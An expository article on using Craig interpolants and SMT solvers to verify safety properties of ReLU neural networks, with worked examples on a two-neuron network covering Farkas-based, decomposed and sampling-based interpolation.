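# Craig interpolation and abstraction for verifying neural networks

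## What is verified, and what a Craig interpolant is

Craig interpolation is a result in mathematical logic that William Craig proved in 1957. When two formulas A and B cannot both be true, there is a third formula, called an interpolant, that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only symbols that A and B share. Since 2003 engineers have used this result to prove that circuits and programs are free of particular errors. A few researchers have applied it to neural networks, where an interpolant can replace a layer or the whole network in a proof that some harmful output is impossible. The literature on interpolation for neural networks consists mainly of one 2019 paper from Caltech and UC San Diego and a series of papers from Lugano in 2025 and 2026. Most of the theory comes from program verification.

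### Networks and safety queries

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when its input is negative. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and returns the weighted sums. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function, and one can ask mathematical questions about it.

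A safety property specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs that must not occur for those inputs. A safety query is the question of whether any input in the given set makes the network produce an unsafe output. The property holds if no such input exists, and any such input is a counterexample. This is narrower than the question of whether the network is right, which usually can't be specified. Nobody has a formula for what makes a picture a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network to recognize one, as Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

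A much-studied network steers an aircraft away from other aircraft. It scores each possible manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest score. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked a property about a slow, distant intruder aircraft. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, its speed is at most 60 and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1145, then the score for doing nothing must stay below 1500. The input set contains every input that satisfies those three inequalities. The unsafe set contains every output in which the score for doing nothing is 1500 or more.

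Local robustness, the most studied property, has the same form. For one image with a known label, the input set contains every image that differs from it by at most some ε in each pixel, and the unsafe set contains every output in which another label scores highest. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) also defines the property for other measures of distance, but the limit per pixel is the common choice. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the input set is a box in 784 dimensions. It contains infinitely many images, so testing cannot check them all. The property is called local because a proof covers only the box around that one image.

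### From network to formula

To put a safety query to a computer, one first turns it into a formula of linear real arithmetic, the logic of inequalities between weighted sums of real variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Weighted sums fit this logic as they stand. A ReLU does not, but it consists of two straight pieces, so y = ReLU(x) becomes

(y = x and x ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and x ≤ 0).

At x = 0 both halves give y = 0, so the overlap does no harm.

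Each neuron has its own copy of this formula, with a variable for its output that the next layer's formulas use as an input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves layer by layer that the solutions of the combined formula are exactly the input-output pairs of the network. In his construction, two neighbouring parts of the network share only the variables for the values that pass between them, which makes it possible to cut the network in two. Albarghouthi shows that the size of the formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections.

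The formula also includes the inequalities for the input set and the unsafe set. A solution consists of an input from the set whose output is unsafe, together with every intermediate value, so the formula has no solution exactly when the property holds. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a formula containing arithmetic has a solution.

Solving the exact formula is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property, and complete, meaning that it always settles the query given enough time. Many methods give up completeness for speed. They replace the set of values the network can produce with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, the network can't produce any. If it does contain some, the violation may be spurious, meaning that the network can't produce those outputs.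 An under-approximation is a subset of the true set, such as the network's outputs on a thousand test images. An unsafe output in this subset is a real violation, but even if all the outputs in it are safe, the network may still produce unsafe outputs on other images.

The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, must be approximated because it has no exact formula in linear real arithmetic. Albarghouthi encloses its curve in boxes, so that for an input between 0 and 1 the formula allows any output from 0.5 to 0.73. Proofs that use these boxes remain valid, but counterexamples may be spurious. ReLU networks don't need this approximation, though encoding them exactly has drawbacks.

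### The cost of the case splits

The "or" in each ReLU makes verification computationally hard. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off removes every "or" and leaves a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ such combinations. The aircraft networks of 2017 had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, so they do better in practice than that number suggests, though not in the worst case.

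Sälzer and Lange prove in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that finding a violation is NP-complete. Membership in NP is easy to show, because one can guess the on/off combination and then solve the linear program. To prove hardness, they translate 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a network with one hidden layer and one output. 3SAT needs inputs of 0 or 1, but a network also accepts everything in between, so they use the sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. On the interval from 0 to 1, this sum reaches its maximum, ½, only at the two ends. The network adds up this term for all n inputs and subtracts a penalty for each clause, which is 0 when the clause is true and never negative. The output can then equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast method for deciding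 whether n/2 is reachable would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

Katz and colleagues published a proof of the same result in 2017, but it relied on a component that was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that this component accepts every input between 0 and 1, and they repair the proof.

Proving that *no* violation exists is the complementary problem. It is coNP-complete, and complete verifiers solve it when they certify a network, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. Running the network on the offending input is enough to check a violation, but no known kind of evidence for safety is always short and easy to check.

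Verification remains hard even when the network is small in other respects. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves completeness for networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the argument of Sälzer and Lange gives a polynomial-time algorithm. This is why methods that remove ReLUs from the query are appealing.

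### Craig's theorem

Craig stated his theorem for implications in first-order logic. If one formula implies another, some formula lies between them: the first implies it, it implies the second, and it uses only vocabulary that both contain. Verification turns this around. "A implies C" is true exactly when A contradicts "not C", so one writes B for "not C" and works with contradictions, which are what solvers report. In this form, which Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, sets out, an interpolant for contradictory formulas A and B is a formula I that meets three conditions:

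1. A implies I.
2. I contradicts B.
3. Every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

The third condition is what gives the theorem its content. Without it, A itself would always do.

In practice, it is not enough for an interpolant to exist, because algorithms are generally designed to avoid quantifiers ("there exists", "for all"). For some kinds of data, such as arrays in programming languages, there are contradictory pairs whose interpolants all need quantifiers. Rümmer notes that linear real arithmetic always has an interpolant without them. An interpolant for a ReLU network can therefore always be a combination of linear inequalities, which describes a region with flat sides, perhaps in several pieces.

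Every point that satisfies A also satisfies I, so I over-approximates A. The interpolant is also an abstraction in the ordinary sense, because it omits the variables private to A and may omit any fact that the conflict with B does not depend on. The query still has no solution when I replaces A.

### Two neurons

A very small network shows all of this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and it computes

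h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2.

Outputs with y ≥ 1.2 are unsafe. Let A consist of the bounds on x1 and x2 (the input box) and the definitions of h1 and h2 (the first layer). Let B consist of y = h1 + h2 and y ≥ 1.2. A and B share the variables h1 and h2.

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 is an interpolant. A implies it because the sum is at most 1 in all four on/off combinations of the neurons: it is 2·x1 − 1 with both on, x1 + x2 − 1 with only the first on, x1 − x2 with only the second on, and 0 with both off. The second condition holds because B requires the sum to be at least 1.2, and the third holds because only h1 and h2 appear in the inequality.

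Separate bounds on each neuron, 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1, are true and mention the right variables, but they are too weak. They allow h1 = h2 = 1, which gives y = 2. This violation is spurious because h1 = 1 requires x2 = 1, while h2 = 1 requires x2 = 0. The bounds don't capture the fact that both neurons read the same input. Verification by interval bounds has the same problem because it computes a separate range for each neuron.

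In the plane of h1 and h2, the values that the first layer can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The separate bounds enclose this triangle in a square, and one corner of the square is in the unsafe region. The interpolant encloses the triangle in a half-plane, which is unbounded and even includes negative values that no ReLU can output. The half-plane still proves the property because it avoids the unsafe region, which matters more than how closely an abstraction fits.

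The abstraction is also guaranteed to work only for the property that produced it. Suppose the last layer computed h1 − h2 instead, and values of 1.2 and above were unsafe. This property also holds, but h1 + h2 ≤ 1 no longer proves it, because h1 = 1 and h2 = −1 satisfy the inequality and give a difference of 2. The interpolant omits the fact that h2 is never negative, which was unnecessary for the original proof but is necessary for this one. Conversely, if the sum were unsafe only from 2.5 upwards, the crude separate bounds on h1 and h2 would be an interpolant after all. A property can also have more than one interpolant. In the original query, h1 + h2 ≤ c is an interpolant for every c from 1 up to, but not including, 1.2.

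A solver that derives I from its proof that A and B conflict has already answered the query. I therefore helps only if it has some further use or can be found with less computation, for example by a good guess. Checking a guess takes two smaller queries, one to confirm that A and "not I" conflict and one to confirm that I and B conflict. With 20 ReLUs on each side of the cut and a single inequality for I, the worst case is about two million on/off combinations instead of about a trillion. However, Craig's theorem does not guarantee a short interpolant, and one with thousands of pieces brings back the case splits that the cut was meant to remove.

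### From circuits to networks

Engineers first used interpolants in verification to check hardware. They already had bounded model checking, which unrolls a circuit for k steps and uses a solver to check whether an error can occur within them. If the solver finds no error, one could still occur at step k + 1. Kenneth McMillan's algorithm of 2003, as Rümmer describes it, puts the starting states and the first step into A, and the later steps and the error into B. The interpolant then over-approximates the states after one step, and the later steps in B still cannot reach an error from these states. The algorithm adds them to the starting set and repeats. Often it soon reaches a set that no further step leaves, which proves that no error can occur at any step. In software, interpolants are also used in counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a loop that checks a coarse model of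 a program, uses each spurious counterexample to make the model more precise, and checks again. The interpolants along a spurious error path supply the facts that the model lacked. *Interpolation Properties and SAT-based Model Checking* (Gurfinkel, Rollini and Sharygina, 2012) lists several tools of this family, including Impact, Whale, FunFrog and eVolCheck.

A feed-forward network is simpler than a program in that it has no loops. Its layers take the place of program steps, so the number of steps is known in advance and the verifier doesn't need to search for a set of states that every further step preserves. The verifier still has to choose where to cut the network.

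### Three places to cut

When the network is cut **at the inputs**, A is only the input set, and B is the entire network together with the unsafe outputs. The shared variables are the inputs, so an interpolant is a region of input space that contains the original set and on which the network is still safe. A itself is always one such region, but larger ones are more interesting. In the two-neuron network, y stays below 1.2 exactly when x1 < 1.1, x1 + x2 < 2.2 and x1 − x2 < 1.2. Together, these inequalities define the largest possible interpolant, which contains the whole input box and an unbounded area to its left. If A is a single classified input, the interpolant is a region containing that input, with the same guarantee throughout. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses this cut. Sharygina worked on both this paper and the 2012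 model-checking paper.

When the interpolant is taken at the outputs, A is the input set together with the entire network, and B is only the unsafe set. An interpolant is then an over-approximation of the outputs the network can produce that contains no unsafe output. Again, one interpolant requires no computation: "not B", which in the example is y < 1.2, but it only restates the property. A stronger interpolant, such as y ≤ 1, also gives the margin by which the network is safe.

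**Between layers.** The two-neuron example uses this cut. Neither A nor the negation of B is already an interpolant, because A and B both have private variables. An interpolant here is a condition on the hidden values that holds for every value the first part of the network can produce from the input set, and for no value from which the second part could reach an unsafe output. The smallest choice is the exact set of producible values, which in the example is the triangle. The largest is the set of all hidden values that lead to a safe output, here h1 + h2 < 1.2. Any region between the two is an interpolant if linear inequalities can describe it, and the hard part is finding a simple one. A deep network can be cut after every layer, so one can look for a sequence of interpolants in which each, together with the next layer, implies the next interpolant. Rümmer gives the general definition,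 which comes from program paths.

The earliest of these uses on a neural network also cuts between layers, but for a different purpose. Narodytska and colleagues worked with binarized networks, whose activations are all −1 or 1, so a purely Boolean formula describes the networks exactly. Their search first finds a candidate, which is a list of activations that the first block of layers can produce from some permitted change to the image. It then checks whether the remaining blocks give the candidate a wrong label. If they don't, the solver returns the activations that were enough to rule it out. Those activations form an interpolant between the candidate and the rest of the network, and the search discards every other candidate that shares them. When no candidates are left, the network is robust on that image.

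They compared this guided search with giving the solver the whole formula, on 200 test instances for each of three digit datasets and three sizes of perturbation. On rotated digits, the guided search settled more instances at every size, with 197 against 179 at the smallest. On digits with a background image, it settled the same number at one size and more at the other two. On plain digits, it settled between 3 and 9 fewer at every size. These interpolants also do less than the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 in the small example. Each one rules out a batch of candidates, and it takes many in succession to achieve what a single abstraction of the layer would.

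## Computing an interpolant from a proof of unsatisfiability

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 for the two-neuron network came from working through four on/off combinations by hand, but a solver can produce it automatically. When an SMT solver finds that A and B conflict, it can output a proof, which a fixed set of rules turns into an interpolant. This is called proof-based interpolation, or syntactic interpolation, because the form of the interpolant follows the form of the proof. Some of the rules are arithmetic and apply to plain lists of linear inequalities. The others are logical and handle the "or" in each ReLU.

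### Farkas' lemma

Any solution to a list of linear inequalities also satisfies every sum of non-negative multiples of them. So if one of these sums is 0 ≤ −1, the list has no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical result of linear programming, states the converse: if a finite list of linear inequalities has no real solution, then one of these sums is 0 ≤ −1. In matrix form, the system Cx ≤ c has no real solution exactly when there is a vector k ≥ 0 with kᵀC = 0 and kᵀc < 0. The first condition makes every variable cancel, and the second makes the remaining right-hand side negative. The entries of k are the Farkas multipliers.

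We can prove the converse by eliminating the variables one at a time. Each inequality that contains x gives either an upper or a lower bound on x. Requiring every lower bound to be at most every upper bound gives a new list without x, which has a solution exactly when the old one does. Once every variable has been eliminated, only comparisons between constants are left, and if the original list had no solution, one of these comparisons is false. Each step only added positive multiples of earlier inequalities, so the false comparison is a weighted sum of the original inequalities, and its weights are the multipliers.

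This elimination is slow because removing a single variable can turn m inequalities into m²/4, as Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2021) note in *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants*. SMT solvers instead use the simplex algorithm, which yields the multipliers as a by-product when it fails to find a solution. A second program can check this part of a proof quickly, using only multiplication and addition.

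### Keeping A's share of the sum

Suppose A and B are plain lists of inequalities and the solver has found multipliers for the two lists together. The interpolant is the weighted sum of A's inequalities alone. McMillan's *An Interpolating Theorem Prover* (2004) gives an example in which A consists of x ≤ y and y ≤ z, and B consists of z ≤ x − 1. With every multiplier equal to 1, the three inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −1. A's two inequalities add up to x ≤ z, which is the interpolant.

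This kind of sum meets all three conditions. A implies it because it is a non-negative combination of A's inequalities. It contradicts B because adding B's share to it gives the impossible inequality. It also contains no variable private to A. In the example, y is private to A, and the complete sum contains no variables, so the y terms must cancel. Since y does not occur in B, they must cancel within A's share.

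The same calculation works on the two-neuron network when both neurons are on. A then contains h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 (an equation counts as two inequalities, and the proof needs only one of each pair), together with the bound x1 ≤ 1. With multipliers 1, 1 and 2, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel and leave

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

B's inequalities y ≤ h1 + h2 and y ≥ 1.2 add up to h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2. The two sums together give 0 ≤ −0.2.

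With strict inequalities, the contradiction may take the form 0 < 0, because a sum that includes a strict inequality with a positive multiplier is itself strict. Rümmer points out that Motzkin's transposition theorem, a relative of Farkas' lemma, covers this case.

### Case splits

A ReLU is an "or" between two lists of inequalities. Farkas' lemma does not apply to an "or", so the solver has to refute each alternative separately. This gives one partial interpolant per alternative, and how they combine depends on which side the "or" came from.

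Suppose A contains "K or L", I is an interpolant for the case K, and J is one for the case L. A implies that one of the two cases holds, so it implies "I or J", but perhaps neither I nor J alone. B contradicts both I and J, so it also contradicts "I or J", which is therefore the interpolant. If B contains "K or L" instead, A implies both I and J, while B contradicts I in the case K and J in the case L. B therefore contradicts "I and J", which is the interpolant.

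In the two-neuron network cut between its layers, both ReLUs belong to A, so the solver refutes the four combinations of ReLU phases and joins the resulting interpolants with "or". B contributes the constraint h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2 to each refutation.

| Neurons on | Inequalities from A, with multipliers other than 1 | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| both | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1; h2 ≤ x1 − x2; x1 ≤ 1 (twice) | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |
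| only the first | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1; h2 ≤ 0; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |
| only the second | h1 ≤ 0; h2 ≤ x1 − x2; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≥ 0 | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |
| neither | h1 ≤ 0; h2 ≤ 0 | h1 + h2 ≤ 0 |

The last inequality implies the other three, so we can drop it from the disjunction, and the whole formula simplifies to h1 + h2 ≤ 1. This simplification is lucky, because the method doesn't guarantee that the partial interpolants of different combinations are parallel, let alone identical.

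### McMillan's rules

Real solvers avoid checking the combinations one by one. Current interpolating solvers have the same basic design as the prover McMillan described in 2004. A SAT solver treats each inequality as a true/false statement, without interpreting its arithmetic, and proposes a set of inequalities that would satisfy the formula's "and"s and "or"s. An arithmetic component then checks whether those inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, it reports which ones caused the contradiction, and the SAT solver adds a rule against choosing that group again. A contradiction often involves only a few neurons, so a single rule can exclude many on/off combinations.

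When no proposals are left, the solver has a proof built from clauses, each made of statements joined by "or". Some come from A, some from B, and some are the rules learned from arithmetic. The proof combines them by resolution, a step that derives "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p or r". It ends with the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

McMillan attaches a partial interpolant to every clause in this proof:

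- A clause from A gets the part of itself that uses only B's variables, or "false" if there is no such part.
- A clause from B gets "true".
- A clause learned from an arithmetic contradiction gets A's share of the Farkas sum.
- A resolution step joins the partial interpolants of its two clauses, with "or" if the statement p contains a variable private to A and with "and" otherwise.

The formula attached to the empty clause is the interpolant. In a purely logical example of McMillan's, A consists of the clauses "b" and "not b or c", and B is the clause "not c". The clause "b" is labeled "false", and "not b or c" is labeled "c". Resolving them on b, which appears only in A, gives a clause labeled "false or c", which simplifies to c. Resolving on c, which A and B share, then gives the empty clause the formula "c and true", so the interpolant is c.

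A statement over shared variables could go to either side, because one may add "p or not p" to A or to B without changing anything. McMillan assigns it to B, and on the two-neuron network this has a visible effect. Suppose A's clauses for the first neuron are "x1 + x2 ≥ 1 or h1 ≤ 0" and "x1 + x2 < 1 or h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1", with similar ones for the second. The statement h1 ≤ 0 involves only a shared variable, so it no longer counts towards A's share of the arithmetic. It returns through the clause that contains it, joined by "and". If the solver resolves these shared statements first and the on/off conditions last, the result is

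(h1 + h2 ≤ 1) or (h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 0) or (h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 1) or (h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0).

Each of the last three brackets implies the first, so the formula describes the same half-plane as before, but with seven inequalities instead of one. A program that uses the formula may not detect the redundancy.

### Stronger and weaker interpolants from one proof

One interpolant is stronger than another if it implies the other, and so describes a smaller region. A single proof can yield interpolants of several strengths.

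Every interpolation method has a dual, which swaps A and B, computes an interpolant for the swapped pair, and negates it. With Farkas multipliers, this means adding up B's inequalities, weighted by their multipliers, and negating the result. In the example, B's inequalities add up to h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2, so the dual interpolant is h1 + h2 < 1.2. The ordinary interpolant stays as close to A as the multipliers permit, while the dual extends to the edge of the region that B excludes.

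For any one arithmetic contradiction, the boundaries of the two interpolants are parallel. A's share and B's share add up to a constant, so each shared variable has opposite coefficients in them. Between the boundaries lies a gap in which one can draw further parallel boundaries, and a factor f between 0 and 1 sets how far across the gap to go. In the example it gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 0.2f,

so f = 0.5 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.1. At f = 1 the inequality has to be strict, since B allows a sum of exactly 1.2. With neither neuron on, the gap runs from 0 to 1.2 and the factor gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.2f. This bound is never looser than 1 + 0.2f, so the "or" still simplifies to a single inequality.

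Whether a stronger or weaker interpolant is better depends on how it will be used. The bound h1 + h2 ≤ 1 still proves the property if the unsafe threshold drops from 1.2 to 1.1, but the dual bound no longer does. If somebody retrains the first layer, the dual bound is more useful, because the old proof of the second layer still applies to any first layer whose outputs sum to less than 1.2. Blicha and colleagues mention the same trade-off for software, where a weaker summary of a function remains valid through more changes to its code.

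### Decomposed interpolants

All the interpolants above use a single inequality for each arithmetic contradiction, which can lose information needed for the proof. Blicha and colleagues show this with a short program that starts with x = 0 and y = 0, then repeats the assignments x := x + y and y := y + 1 any number of times. The property to prove is that x never becomes negative. A model checker that relies on Farkas interpolants derives x + y ≥ 0 at the start, can't prove that the loop preserves it, then derives x + 2y ≥ 0, x + 3y ≥ 0, and so on without terminating. It needs x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 as separate facts, but each Farkas interpolant combines them into one sum.

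The decomposed Farkas interpolant, which the group introduced in 2019, avoids merging A's inequalities into one. They need to be added only to remove private variables, so the method splits the sum into smaller sums that are each free of private variables and joins them with "and". For the program's first query, it returns "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", which the loop preserves, and the checker finishes.

To find the smaller sums, Blicha and colleagues write A's coefficients for the private variables as a matrix L with one row per inequality. A vector of multipliers w cancels the private variables exactly when Lᵀw = 0, so the solver's multipliers lie in the null space of Lᵀ. If that null space has dimension 1, there is only one way to cancel the variables, up to scale, and the sum can't be split. If it has dimension n, the algorithm computes n basis vectors by Gauss–Jordan elimination. If a vector has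 a negative entry, the algorithm adds enough of the solver's original multipliers to make the vector non-negative. After rescaling, the n vectors add up to the original multipliers, and each contributes one inequality. The 2019 version used a heuristic that could miss a decomposition, but the 2021 algorithm finds one whenever one exists.

On the two-neuron network, whether the interpolant splits depends on which neurons are on. With only the first neuron on, it splits into h2 ≤ 0, which contains no private variable, and h1 ≤ 1. With both neurons on, it doesn't split, because only multipliers in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 cancel the two private variables from the three inequalities. No split could have worked, since separate bounds on h1 and h2 are too weak to prove the property. Across all four combinations of on and off, the decomposed method produces the same seven inequalities as McMillan's treatment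 of shared statements, and they again describe the half-plane h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

Splitting can also go too far if all of A's variables are shared, as they are when the network is cut at its inputs. No variables need to be cancelled, so every inequality becomes a separate piece. The decomposed interpolant then hardly generalises, because it only lists the parts of A that the proof used.

Interpolants of intermediate strength also exist. In an example from Blicha and colleagues, with the variables renamed, A consists of a ≤ −p, c ≤ −p, b ≤ p and d ≤ p, and B is a + b + c + d ≥ 1, so p is private to A. The Farkas interpolant is a + b + c + d ≤ 0. An older and simpler heuristic splits it into a + b ≤ 0 and c + d ≤ 0. The 2021 algorithm finds a + b ≤ 0, a + d ≤ 0 and b + 2c + d ≤ 0. Eliminating p completely gives the strongest possible interpolant, which consists of a + b ≤ 0, a + d ≤ 0, b + c ≤ 0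 and c + d ≤ 0. Complete elimination can take an enormous amount of computation on larger systems, whereas the decomposition takes polynomial time.

The decomposed method also has a dual, which splits B's share and negates the result. Negation turns "and" into "or", so the dual may be a disjunction. Suppose the unsafe outputs were those with h1 ≥ 0.6 and h2 ≥ 0.6. With both neurons on, B's share would still be h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2 and the plain dual would still be h1 + h2 < 1.2. The decomposed dual would be "h1 < 0.6 or h2 < 0.6", a larger region that isn't convex.

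For a fixed set of multipliers, the five variants form a chain in which each implies the next:

decomposed ⇒ Farkas ⇒ factor f ⇒ dual ⇒ decomposed dual.

Case splits preserve the order as long as the proof and the logical rules stay the same, because joining formulas with "and" and "or" never reverses an implication between their parts. Labbaf and colleagues made all five variants available for neural networks, using McMillan's rules for the logic in each.

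Different sets of logical rules also produce interpolants of different strengths. *Interpolant Strength* (D'Silva, Kroening and colleagues, 2010) presents a general system that includes the earlier sets of rules and makes it possible to rank them by this strength. *Leveraging Interpolant Strength in Model Checking* (Rollini, Sery and Sharygina) describes the possible interpolants for one resolution proof as a lattice, an ordering in which any two interpolants have a closest common stronger one and a closest common weaker one.

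Having more interpolants to choose from makes it harder to get several that fit together. For a single contradiction in a chain of layers, ordinary Farkas interpolants fit automatically. The sum for the first three layers is the sum for the first two plus the third layer's share, so the interpolant after layer two and the third layer together imply the interpolant after layer three. Program verification often needs interpolants for a tree instead, where several functions return values to one caller. In *Farkas-Based Tree Interpolation*, Asadi, Blicha and colleagues prove that Farkas interpolants always fit together in a tree, and that decomposed ones do if the splitting takes the tree into account. The two duals and the factor-based variant don't guarantee this. Even Farkas interpolants can fail to fit together if the solver assigns a shared inequality to one part of the problem for one interpolant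 and to another part for the next.

### Dependence on the proof

Varying the strength moves an interpolant's boundaries or splits them up, while a different proof can change its shape altogether. This is easiest to see with the two-neuron network cut at its inputs. Let A be the single input x1 = x2 = 0.5, and let B be the whole network with y ≥ 1.2, without the bounds on the inputs. The ReLUs are now in B, so the partial interpolants combine with "and".

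One proof refutes each combination of on and off neurons using only the neurons' formulas. When both neurons are on, y = 2·x1 − 1, so an unsafe output requires x1 ≥ 1.1, but A contributes x1 ≤ 0.5. When only the first is on, an unsafe output requires x1 + x2 ≥ 2.2, but A contributes x1 + x2 ≤ 1. When only the second is on, an unsafe output requires x1 − x2 ≥ 1.2, but A contributes x1 ≤ x2. When neither is on, the output is 0, which contradicts B without using A. Together, the three inequalities from A define a wedge that opens to the left, with its tip at the given input.

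Another proof also uses the conditions that switch the neurons on and off. If only the first neuron is on, then x1 ≤ x2, so x1 + x2 ≥ 2.2 requires x2 ≥ 1.1. This contradicts x2 ≤ 0.5, which A contributes. If only the second is on, then x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so x1 − x2 ≥ 1.2 requires x2 ≤ −0.1. This contradicts x2 ≥ 0.5, which A also contributes. The interpolant is now "x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 = 0.5", which is a half-line.

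Both proofs are correct and use the same number of inequalities, and nothing in the solver's task favours the first. A slightly different order of case splits, or a different choice among equally good simplex steps, could produce a useless region instead of a useful one. The first proof also gives the largest possible dual interpolant for this cut, the entire region where the network is safe, while the second gives only a strip of that region, x1 < 1.1 with x2 between −0.1 and 1.1.

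The dependence has an advantage. Proofs tend to leave out what is irrelevant, and Rümmer gives this as a reason why they are a good source of abstractions. An inequality with multiplier 0 contributes nothing, and a variable that no part of the proof needs doesn't appear in the interpolant. But a short refutation of each case can make the combined formula more complicated. If the unsafe outputs are those with h1 ≥ 0.6 and h2 ≥ 0.6, and the cut is between the layers again, the case with only the first neuron on has a very short refutation, namely that h2 is 0 and so can't be 0.6. Its partial interpolant is h2 ≤ 0. With only the second neuron on it is h1 ≤ 0, and with neither on it is one of these two. The final interpolant is

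h1 + h2 ≤ 1 or h1 ≤ 0 or h2 ≤ 0.

This no longer simplifies, although h1 + h2 ≤ 1 alone would have been a valid interpolant. The method uses the easiest available explanation for each case and does not search for one that covers them all.

McMillan proves that his method takes time proportional to the length of the proof, and that the interpolant's size is also at most proportional to that length if repeated subformulas are stored only once. But in the worst case, a proof has to handle exponentially many on/off combinations of neurons separately, and the interpolant can contain a piece from each. On trained networks, Labbaf and colleagues report average interpolant sizes from about 20 inequalities to more than 67,000, depending on the network and the variant. Methods that guess an interpolant from samples start with a simple shape and make it more complicated only if a check fails.

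### Solvers that produce interpolants

OpenSMT, MathSAT and SMTInterpol are SMT solvers that support interpolation in linear real arithmetic. All three are general-purpose and supported interpolation long before anyone used it on trained ReLU networks.

The recent work on neural networks uses OpenSMT, a solver from the group in Lugano. It has been in development since 2008 and is still active. It offers the widest choice among the variants above because the same group invented several of them. *An Update on the OpenSMT Solver* (Kolárik, Blicha and colleagues, 2024) lists explanations of neural network decisions among the solver's uses. Kolárik, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2026) built a parallel solver on top of OpenSMT in *Parallel SMT Solving via Iterative Tree Partitioning*, and *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses OpenSMT on image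 classifiers.

SMTInterpol is an open-source solver written in Java. *SMTInterpol* (Hoenicke, 2026) describes the version that entered that year's solver competition, which computes interpolants for all the theories it supports and checks its own proofs before it reports an answer. MathSAT 5 is a solver from the Italian research institute FBK. Its functions include Craig interpolants, proofs and support for linear arithmetic, according to FBK's *MathSAT* page.

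## Computing an interpolant from samples, polytopes and separating hyperplanes

An interpolant can also come from a guess. Take a few points that satisfy A and a few that satisfy B, put a flat boundary between the two groups, and let a solver check whether the rest of A and B lies on the correct sides. If some point doesn't, add it to the samples and guess again. This is sampling-based interpolation, or semantic interpolation, because the result depends on which points satisfy A and B and not on the steps of a proof. (Researchers who merge neurons use "semantic" in a different sense.)

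The solver only has to confirm that A implies I and that I contradicts B; it doesn't have to refute A and B together. The boundary uses only shared variables, so any guess I that passes both checks is an interpolant.

### Three guesses for the two-neuron network

We again cut the two-neuron network between its layers, so the shared variables are h1 and h2. The points that satisfy A fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every point with h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2 satisfies B. We take (1, 0) as the first sample from A and (1, 1) as the first from B.

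The line farthest from both points runs halfway between them, which gives the guess h2 ≤ 0.5. The first check fails because the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 produces the point (0, 1), which then joins A's samples.

The next line must have (1, 0) and (0, 1) on one side and (1, 1) on the other. The widest gap lies between the lines h1 + h2 = 1 and h1 + h2 = 2, so the guess is h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5. A does imply this inequality, but the second check fails: (0.6, 0.6) satisfies both the guess and B. With that point among B's samples, the line moves to the middle of a narrower gap and the guess becomes

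h1 + h2 ≤ 1.1.

Both checks now pass. From four sample points, the loop has produced the same inequality that Farkas interpolation gives with a factor of 0.5.

The guarantee comes entirely from the two checks, which cover every point of A and B, and not from the four sampled points. Poor samples therefore cannot make the result unsound, but they can make it less precise or slower to compute. If the solver had returned (0.65, 0.65) instead of (0.6, 0.6), the third guess would have been h1 + h2 ≤ 1.15, which is also valid but looser. If it had returned (0.7, 0.7), the guess would have been h1 + h2 ≤ 1.2, which fails because B contains points whose sum is exactly 1.2, and the loop would have needed another round.

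### Interpolants as classifiers

Sharma, Nori and Aiken (2012), in *Interpolants as Classifiers*, proposed treating the guessing step as binary classification, the machine-learning task of finding a rule that separates two groups of labeled examples. They label A's samples +1 and B's samples −1 and use standard software to train a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the hyperplane with the largest distance to the nearest examples on either side. These nearest examples, called support vectors, alone determine the hyperplane, so adding samples far from the boundary does not change it.

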